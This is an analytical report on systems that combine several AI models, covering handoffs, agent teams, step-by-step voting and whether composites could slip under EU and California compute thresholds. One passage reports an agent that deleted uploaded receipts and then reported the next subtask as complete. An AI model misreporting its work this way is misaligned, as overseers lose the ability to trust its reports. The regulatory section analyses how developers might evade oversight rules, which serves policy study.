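Systems that combine frontier models can outperform every single model for a while. When ARC Prize announced Land's result, no single model on its leaderboard came within 18 points. Tuning is unlikely to explain much of that lead, because the system scored only three points lower on the hidden puzzles than on the public ones Land had used for tuning, even though it ran without some of its coding tools in the official run.

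In practice, a combined system mostly gives its users the next model's ability early and at a high price. Poetiq's loop gave Gemini 3 Pro about the score that GPT-5.2 soon reached for $1.90 per puzzle. Land expects the same to happen to any fixed design, with its lead over its best member shrinking as the members improve. A two-month lead may still be worth paying for if a user needs the answer now and can afford $39 for each one.

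All five record attempts relied on at least one frontier model. Cheaper systems scored far lower on the same kind of puzzle. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 competition, for example, solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private set at $0.20 per puzzle.

A better model can also improve results by more than any of these combinations did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to ARC-AGI-2. That nearly quadrupled the previous record of 7.8%, held by GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the combinations here, Poetiq's loop had the largest verified relative gain over a component model, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score by about three quarters.

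## Do teams of models hold together on long tasks?

Most of the tests so far end in a single answer, which software can compare with other answers or run through a checker. A long task is a chain of decisions, each constraining the later ones. Suppose a developer asks an agent (a model that works in a loop, taking actions and reading the results) to rebuild an online shop's payment system. Early on, the agent decides to store prices in cents. Fifty steps later, it writes the page that shows the customer's bill in dollars. If it has lost track of the earlier decision, every bill will be a hundred times too high. It then has to notice the error, find the cause and fix the page without breaking anything else. It also has to avoid drifting from the developer's request into side problems.

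A single agent has a record of its own actions and their results in its context, the text a model reads before each step. A team usually splits that record among its models. The model that writes the billing page may receive only a note that the price table is finished. If the note doesn't mention that prices are in cents, the model has to find that out again or guess. Whoever writes the note therefore has to predict what the next model will need.

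### What one model can use of another's unfinished work

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much a model loses when it inherits a half-finished job. They had Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, repair real software bugs that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. They interrupted it at set points, such as after its first edit or its first test result, and gave the work to a successor. The successor always received the original request and the edited files. The other information varied:

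| Received besides the files | Solved, Qwen as successor | Median actions and results | Solved, Devstral as successor | Median actions and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4% | 99 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Summary | 51.4% | 53 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Notes under fixed headings | 50.8% | 55 | 44.8% | 125 |
| Full record | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 73 |

When the successor had only the files, it spent much of its effort working out what its predecessor had changed and tested. A summary saved Qwen most of that effort. For Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter model, the full record added 15 points, while a summary added only about nine.

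The solved rates overstate how well these takeovers worked, because in 61 of the 181 interrupted jobs the bug was already fixed and the successor only had to avoid undoing the repair. In the 110 jobs that still needed finishing, even the best form of handoff led to a solution only 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the successor.

When one model takes over from another, passing on the full record isn't always best. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, ran 58,000 attempts at the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, switching models partway through. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models each handoff recovered, where 0% means matching the weak model alone and 100% means matching the strong one.

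| Received besides the files | Weak to strong, Claude | Weak to strong, GPT | Strong to weak, Claude | Strong to weak, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A strong model did best when it saw none of the weak model's reasoning. A weak model did worst when it had the strong model's edits but not its reasoning. This is probably because a model's reasoning includes mistakes as well as discoveries, and a weak model's reasoning includes more mistakes.

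A cascade that switches models partway through a long task can cost more than using the stronger model alone. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full record, the average cost was $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for Opus alone, because Opus had to process Haiku's long history at every step. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 and solved more tasks. The GPT pair cost less than Sol alone, at $0.36 compared with $0.47, but lost most of Sol's advantage.

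The damage from a handoff depends on the kind of work. On web-search questions, Sol recovered 96% of the gap when it took over from Luna, presumably because a useful page remains useful whichever model found it, but the combination cost more than Sol alone. Ganz and colleagues ran each coding configuration only once per task, so small differences between the forms of handoff may be due to chance.

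### Dividing a task among several agents

Agents can also work side by side. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study they revised in April 2026, compared a single agent with four designs for a team:

- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator agent divides the task, checks the parts and combines them.
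- **Decentralised:** the agents debate as equals.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. Every design had the same tools and prompts and roughly the same total number of tokens. The changes below are relative to the single agent's average score.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
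|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's regulatory filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator can combine their findings at the end. Centralised teams solved 63.1% of these tasks.

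In PlanCraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Independent teams solved 17.0% of these tasks.

With a fixed token budget, messages between agents leave fewer tokens for reasoning. A single agent took about seven turns per task and a centralised team about 28. At the average of 4,800 tokens per task, the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the team had 170. A larger budget could avoid some of this loss. For example, OpenAI's multi-agent Ultra mode outperformed a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent on a later version of Terminal-Bench, but their budgets weren't equal.

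Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The table fits this only loosely, since the best team gained on Workbench, where the single agent was strongest. The statistical support is also weaker than they suggest. They call this saturation their most robust result, but the coefficient for the growing harm from extra agents fails their strictest check. The coefficient for the single agent's score passes, but it mainly reflects that teams also score higher on tasks that suit single agents. The threshold did match the results in about 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two coding tests, though each test used only 20 tasks.

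Their regression model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variation between configurations it wasn't fitted to. A version that uses only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents does almost as well, at 0.360. The full regression is more useful for ranking designs. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks as the data it was fitted to.

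The study used the tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. This "error amplification" was 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in teams with central checking. The actual failure rates were much closer together, at 53.4% of tasks for single agents, 63.0% for independent teams and 53.7% for centralised teams. Central checking removed nearly all the harm of working in a team, but on average it didn't make the team better than one agent.

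An orchestrator also seems to have helped with memory. Centralised teams left out facts established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. But each task involved only a few thousand tokens, so no agent had much to remember. The record could reach 121,000 tokens in the coding runs described later in this section.

Kim and colleagues didn't directly compare teams of small models with a frontier model. In their closest test, they mixed stronger and weaker models in 13 teams for web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams whose members worked as equals scored two points higher, which the researchers mostly credit to the stronger member.

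### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why teams of agents fail, which scores alone don't show, by reading what the agents wrote and did. They studied seven popular frameworks for building such teams. Experts read 150 records closely and built a list of failure types from what they saw, rather than starting from a theory. They revised the definitions until different readers' labels largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. A language model, whose labels the researchers had checked against those of people, then labelled a larger collection, which has more than 1,600 records in the conference version of the paper.

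The result is a list of 14 failure types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives frequencies for most of them and presents these as results for its own agents, but the figures match those Cemri and colleagues published.

| Demand of a long task | Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
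| Keeping the goal | Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Remembering earlier work | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| Noticing errors | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| Sharing information | Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
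| | Withholding information | 0.8% |

Misalignment between agents makes up 32.3% of the failures, but the largest part of that group (13.2%) is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning. A single agent can also make that mistake and most of the others in the table. Outright failures to pass on or use information are fairly rare. Cemri and colleagues didn't count the same failures in single agents, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the problems come from working in a team.

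They may also understate the loss of context, because the teams they studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in teams whose agents keep private records, and finds types missing from the earlier list, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the ability it needs. Cemri and colleagues report overall failure rates from 41% to 86.7%, depending on the framework, but these rates come from older models and are weak evidence about teams built in late 2026.

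### How long can open-weight models work alone?

A composite without a frontier model depends on how well its members handle long tasks. The best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon means the model has a 50% chance of completing work that takes a skilled person an hour, not that it can run for an hour.

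METR has published little on open-weight models. According to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models*, its last result for a Chinese model was a time horizon of 58 minutes, for a version of Kimi K2 in November 2025. The horizon was only 15 minutes for an 80% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. The results for the two models come from different versions of the test, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the test has too few tasks of that length. So there is no precise measure of the gap, and newer open models such as Kimi K3 may have narrowed it.

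A forum user, louismegatron, argues that Chinese open models could match leading American models of the same period on METR's older tests if they were run twice, and would still cost less. On a logistic curve through Kimi K2's two horizons, a second independent attempt would raise the 50% horizon from 58 minutes to about two hours and 17 minutes. But repeated runs are unlikely to be independent, and the frontier model could also be run twice. Recognising the good run is also harder on long tasks, because checking several hours of work can be a substantial job.

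Developers of open models have been working on longer tasks. *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes how Moonshot has steadily extended the time its models can usefully work alone. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

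Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent comparison in *AgentBaton*. They ran open and closed models with the same simple software and a two-hour limit per task. DeepSWE has 113 large programming jobs in real projects, while Terminal-Bench 2.1 has more varied and often shorter tasks.

| Model | DeepSWE | Cost per DeepSWE task | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | 73.5% | $4.73 | 86.5% |
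| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | $5.32 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.3% | $9.91 | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.5% | $6.15 | 86.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 61.1% | $3.16 | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.2% | $0.40 | 82.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (open) | 29.2% | not counted | 69.7% |

Kimi K3, the largest open model, led on DeepSWE and was about one point behind Sol on Terminal-Bench. Qwen, the small open model, was 18 points behind Sol on Terminal-Bench and 39 points behind on DeepSWE. This wider gap is consistent with small differences in reliability adding up over a long task, but DeepSWE may also be harder for reasons other than length.

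The ranking at the top is uncertain. All the closed models ran at their maximum effort setting, but Opus 5 scored 75.2% one setting lower, slightly more than Kimi K3. The comparison also leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest closed models when the paper appeared in October 2026. Two hours is also a short test of endurance. On AISI's simulated networks, a much longer test, open models were about seven months behind.

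### Switching models partway through a task

No published test appears to have compared a team of only weaker models with a current frontier model on tasks that take many hours. The closest is an experiment by Li and colleagues in which one model starts a job and another finishes it.

The order in which the models work matters. When Qwen did the first 30% of its usual steps on DeepSWE and Kimi K3 took over, the pair solved 62.0% of the tasks at best, well below the 73.5% Kimi solved alone. When Qwen did 75% before the switch, the pair solved 50.4%. Kimi put part of its effort into recovering from Qwen's errors. In the other order, Kimi could do the first 45% and leave the rest to Qwen with almost no loss.

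One of the paper's examples shows what the stronger model, Sol, contributes. The task was to fit peaks in spectrometer data. When Sol passed the task to the smaller model, Qwen, early, without working out what the horizontal axis meant, Qwen fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinates. When Sol worked out the conversion first, Qwen finished the task correctly. Finding the conversion was the hard part, and Qwen was able to do the rest.

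Choosing the moment to switch is difficult. When Li and colleagues told the strong models to hand over once the hard part was done, Kimi never did and GLM-5.3 did in only six of 113 tasks. A router that read only the task description was no better, sending just one task in the test to Qwen. AgentBaton instead uses a separate 2-billion-parameter model, which reads the record after every turn and looks for signs such as a working draft and a useful test result. Li and colleagues trained it on 4,000 recorded attempts in which another AI system had marked the best point to switch.

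With AgentBaton, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen together solved 72.6% of the DeepSWE tasks at $1.28 each. The pair scored higher than Sol and than Opus 5 at maximum effort, but Kimi alone scored higher still, so the combination added no ability. It cut the cost by 73%, but that figure overstates the saving because Li and colleagues counted Qwen's computation as free, on the grounds that a developer can run it on local hardware.

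Kimi K3 at its high effort setting, handing over to GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 79.6% of the tasks for $1.60 each. The best single model at any setting, Opus 5, solved 75.2% for $8.90 each. Neither Kimi nor Luna was at the frontier in October 2026, so this is the best evidence that weaker models can gain from working together on a long task.

The evidence is still weak. The difference is five tasks out of 113, and the winning pair was the best of 33 combinations of models and effort settings. The two-hour time limit may also explain part of the gain. Opus 5 scored eight points lower at maximum effort than at the next setting down, perhaps because it ran out of time more often, and a fast second model could raise the score just by finishing in time. Li and colleagues also don't report how well Luna would do with the same money, which would pay for four attempts at each task.

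## Can small models complete long tasks if every step is put to a vote?

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will make about 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. Voting on finished attempts wouldn't help, because virtually all of them would contain mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) put every step to a vote instead. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to complete a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without an error.

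The puzzle, Towers of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. MAKER solved it with 20 disks.

Single models fail much earlier. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple asked reasoning models to write out all the moves in one answer. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. With ten disks, they usually made a wrong move within about the first 100 of the 1,023 required.

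### One move per call

MAKER has three parts:

1. **One step per call.** Each call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returns the next move and the position that results. The software passes on only the winning answer, so no call has to read the history of the task.
2. **Voting until one answer leads by *k*.** The software samples answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. With *k* = 3, an answer can win by 3–0 or 4–1, but at 3–1 the sampling continues. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly.
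3. **Discarding suspicious replies.** If a reply is longer than 750 tokens or not in the required format, the software throws it away and samples another.

Long replies were often a sign of confused reasoning. In one, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly assumed it could move a disk that had another on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and went back and forth over the contradiction until it ran out of tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

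### How many votes a million steps need

Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p* and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for a vote. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image that puts the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

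1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

To complete *s* steps, the right answer has to win *s* times in a row, which has probability

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

For *p* = 99% and the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

| Required lead *k* | Chance that the vote gets a step wrong | Chance of completing the puzzle | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
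| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times rarer. A lead of five would therefore give the same 99% chance of completing a task of about 100 million steps. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* × ln *s*.

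Giving each call more steps has the opposite effect, because the cost rises exponentially. If one call had to make 1,000 moves, only about one answer in 23,000 would get every move right. The software would need tens of thousands of samples to find even two matching correct answers.

Voting on every step favours cheap models. For a 95% chance of completing the puzzle, a model that is right 99% of the time needs a lead of four votes, while one that is right 99.9% of the time needs a lead of three. The second model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but it is worth paying only about a third more per call to use it.

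Meyerson and colleagues found that small models without special reasoning training were about as accurate on single moves as more advanced reasoning models. They estimated that GPT-4.1-mini needed a lead of three votes for a 95% chance of success. By the formula, that is enough only if the model is right at least 99.6% of the time. The full run took more than three million calls. They estimated that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but found its hosting service less reliable.

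### What the model didn't have to work out

Every prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so GPT-4.1-mini didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk.

The researchers also specified how to divide the task into steps, the number of steps and the exact form of the answer. The strategy allows only one right move in each position, so they could measure the model's accuracy on a sample of moves before paying for the full run.

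Towers of Hanoi is also unusual because each call needs only the current position and the previous move. In the previous section's online shop example, the billing page depends on a decision made fifty steps earlier, so every call in between would have to pass that decision on.

Meyerson and colleagues made these choices to test execution separately from what they call insight, which includes finding a strategy. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, likewise describes MAKER as "flawless execution of a known plan".

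Single models do seem to fail this puzzle through errors in execution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and other models could write, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, a short program that solves it for 15 disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit rule for a ten-disk version with shuffled labels. Their accuracy fell as one would expect from an accumulation of small random errors rather than a breakdown in reasoning.

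MAKER therefore overcame a real weakness, but a short program could have solved the same puzzle far more cheaply. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps, rather than because they needed to solve it.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Extra votes make the right answer less likely to win on any step where one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose the model gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time. The right answer wins 35% of the time if an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, and 12% of the time if it needs a lead of ten. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be the most common.

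A single step like this can make a long task fail. If the vote always goes wrong on one step in 100,000, a million-step task has only about a 0.005% chance of success, even if every other step is perfect. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that adding voters to a majority vote can't fix a step on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and there was no move that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence that its errors were independent, because a sample of 1% of the moves would probably miss a handful of difficult ones.

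The full run contained some shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The number was much higher when the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of reply improved average accuracy slightly, but removing some of the shared errors mattered more.

One move took 18 rounds of voting. Each position lists the disks on a peg from bottom to top, but in the wrong answers the model mistook one peg's bottom disk for its top disk and illegally put disk 13 on that peg. Some answers gave the same move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as two separate candidates. The right answer eventually won, and further samples confirmed its lead. If the model had misread that position more often, the run could have ended only 1% of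 the way through.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle on which voting does break down. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers have to swap sides along a row with one empty cell. The researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini a correct strategy, asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes. They compared this with their own method, LEAD:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Solved by voting on every move | Solved by LEAD |
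|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

o4-mini was almost always right on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones in the larger puzzles, so the wrong move usually won the vote. The next call then received a wrong position and no history, so it couldn't detect the error.

LEAD gives the model some context back. If the first answers for a move differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The software then votes on what those predictions imply for the current move. Looking ahead can expose a mistake that leads to a contradiction, but LEAD uses about four to five times as many tokens as voting alone. It can still accept a wrong move if all the first answers agree. Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first answers to 70 to make this less likely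 on the longest puzzles they gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B.

The voting system in this comparison left out MAKER's third part, the format check, which could have helped. On its hardest moves, o4-mini's main error was dropping a red checker from a long row. MAKER's format check for Towers of Hanoi rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, and a similar count would catch a missing checker. MAKER might do better on this puzzle than the vote did, but only because its designer could write a rule that detects this mistake.

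Different models had trouble with mostly different moves, so a vote among several models might succeed on a step where one of them would fail alone. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but didn't test it.

### Trying the method on other work

Meyerson and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on multiplication as a first step towards planning. GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones and voted on the proposals, then solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model chose the steps itself this time, but each problem still had one right answer and familiar methods for finding it.

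No one appears to have published results from using MAKER itself on software or research tasks. Several 2026 papers have tested voting or decomposition on less structured tasks, with mixed results.

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested models on planning workflows, including choosing tools. With Qwen3.5-9B, a wrong plan beat an available correct one on 25 tasks. When the researchers repeated the process, the same wrong plan won on 24 of them. Many wrong plans had a valid structure but used the wrong tool or mixed up how the steps depended on each other, so a format check like MAKER's wouldn't have caught them.

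Voting can also make a model worse at checking individual steps. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models judged the steps of mathematical solutions. On one measure that used altered test material, majority voting lowered gpt-oss-20B's score from 76% to 32%. The same model had looked like the cheapest choice for Towers of Hanoi. Voting was more useful after fine-tuning, when a model had learned the right rule and only occasionally misapplied it.

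Splitting a task into subtasks can itself cause failures. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested a GPT-5 agent on long, repetitive computer tasks. Splitting the tasks into explicit subtasks lowered both of the agent's overall scores, from 33.9 to 29.1 and from 25.3 to 16.0. In one run, the agent finished four subtasks, then removed receipts it had already uploaded and looked for them in the wrong folder. It couldn't restore them, but later reported the next subtask as complete. The agent didn't use voting, so the result is evidence only about splitting tasks.

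*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a more successful system, with a reported score of 100% on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps. The system divides the work among agents with separate roles, checks the results of their actions and can recover from errors. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) also recommends combining decomposition with checks, and cites MAKER as an example. But its theory assumes that the checks are sound, and a wrong answer can win a vote by a wide margin.

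### Reliable execution is only part of a long task

A task of a million moves is very long by step count, but the model never has to decide what the task requires. The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons can take skilled people hours, partly because they have to work out what to do. MAKER's result is therefore little evidence of how well GPT-4.1-mini would do on METR's tasks.

It does show that occasional mistakes needn't rule out a small model for long tasks. If a developer has a correct procedure, self-contained steps and answers that are easy to compare, a few extra votes can make the model much more reliable. However, an ordinary program can already do much of the work that meets these conditions.

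The method would be more valuable where each step requires a model to interpret language, such as applying a written policy to thousands of letters. Correct answers in such tasks may be worded differently, so the software can't tally votes by exact match. Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting a model decide which answers mean the same thing, but that model could make mistakes too. An ambiguous letter might also produce the same wrong answer in most of the votes.

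The small models also need to be given a procedure. A frontier model could write it and leave the execution to them, as Qwen finished the spectrometer task once Sol had found the conversion. That could save a lot of money on a long job, but the composite would still depend on a frontier model for the procedure.

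## Could a developer use a combined system to escape rules written for single models?

Some laws apply stricter rules to AI models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. A developer might split that computation among several models, each below the threshold, and combine them to match the ability of a regulated model. This is practical only if every model is below the threshold, the combined system is as capable as the models lawmakers had in mind, and the approach costs less than obeying the rules.

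### The thresholds

The EU AI Act sets the lowest training-compute threshold for powerful models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A provider can contest the classification but must supply the evidence.

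The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

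California's limit is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law includes affiliated companies' revenue in that figure, but it has no similar rule for combining the compute of separate models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations.

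The United States has no federal compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

### Does the EU add up the compute of combined models?

Whether a developer can escape the rules this way depends on how they combine the models. If they merge or average the trained parameters of several models to make a new one, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute that went into all the originals toward the new model's compute total. The same applies when a developer starts training from existing parameters.

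The models in a composite stay separate, and the guidelines' annex on training compute has no rule for adding their compute together. Under the annex, providers should count all compute that contributed to "the model's capabilities", so each model has its own total.

Suppose a developer has two models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Merging their parameters produces one model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. If the developer instead has both models answer and a third combine the answers, each of the two still counts as 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

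Under its guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A developer therefore can't fine-tune one base model into five specialists and count each separately. If the base model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each specialist took another 5 × 10²³, the total would probably count as 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the totals separate, the developer would have to pay for several pre-training runs.

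Some legal uncertainty remains because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The line between a model and a system is also unsettled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) treat the parameters and source code as the model and everything beyond them, including calls to other models, as the system. They point out that there is no common definition and ask regulators to provide one.

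### Can every component stay below the limit?

The rule of thumb *C* ≈ 6*ND* gives a rough answer. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Three such models total 9.9 × 10²⁴, so they would stay just below the EU threshold even if the Commission added them together. A fourth would bring the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵.

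The guidelines give the same formula but with the total number of parameters, because they apply it to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Using the total would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, overestimating its training compute by a factor of about 18.

The table repeats the calculation for other open-weight models. The last two estimates are published figures, and the others come from the rule of thumb.

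| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Models of this size that fit under 10²⁵ in total | Models of this size that fit under 10²⁶ in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, 8.59 billion parameters | 5.4 × 10²³ | 18 | 184 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 10 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is only 3% below the EU threshold, too close for an outsider to tell which side it is on. The legal total includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, even data the developer later discards. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error in providers' estimates. With the same margin, the true figure for V4-Pro could be from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵.

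The best open-weight models are probably above the EU threshold. Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, so training it on 16 trillion tokens would be enough to cross the threshold. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 used nearly twice as much compute as K2. If Moonshot trained K3 on twice as many tokens as K2, its training compute would be 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built on K3, would be above the threshold too. A developer who wants to stay below the threshold in Europe would therefore have to do without the strongest open components.

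K3 would reach California's limit only after training on about 160 trillion tokens. Nearly any composite of open-weight models has components below that limit, whether or not its developer considered the law.

### Would the composite be capable enough?

The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level to rise as those models improve. A composite of weaker models would therefore have to match current frontier models to have the capabilities the law targets. In the evidence reviewed earlier, composites did so on selected benchmarks, but not across many kinds of work, and least of all on long tasks.

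The best results also came from components that may be above the EU threshold. The best pair on long programming tasks included Kimi K3. OpenRouter's budget panel from May 2026 included DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is borderline, and Gemini 3 Flash, whose training compute is not public.

Avengers, which routes between ten small models, is a clearer case. If training each model had taken as much compute as training the 8.59-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4, the total would be 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over half the threshold. But Avengers only matched GPT-4.1, which wasn't the strongest model of its time, and only on a selected set of questions.

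A developer who only wants to match an older model that is above the threshold doesn't need a combined system. Better training methods have already let Kimi K2.5, which is below the threshold, overtake GPT-4, which is above it. Heim and Koessler describe this kind of progress as a gradual trend rather than circumvention.

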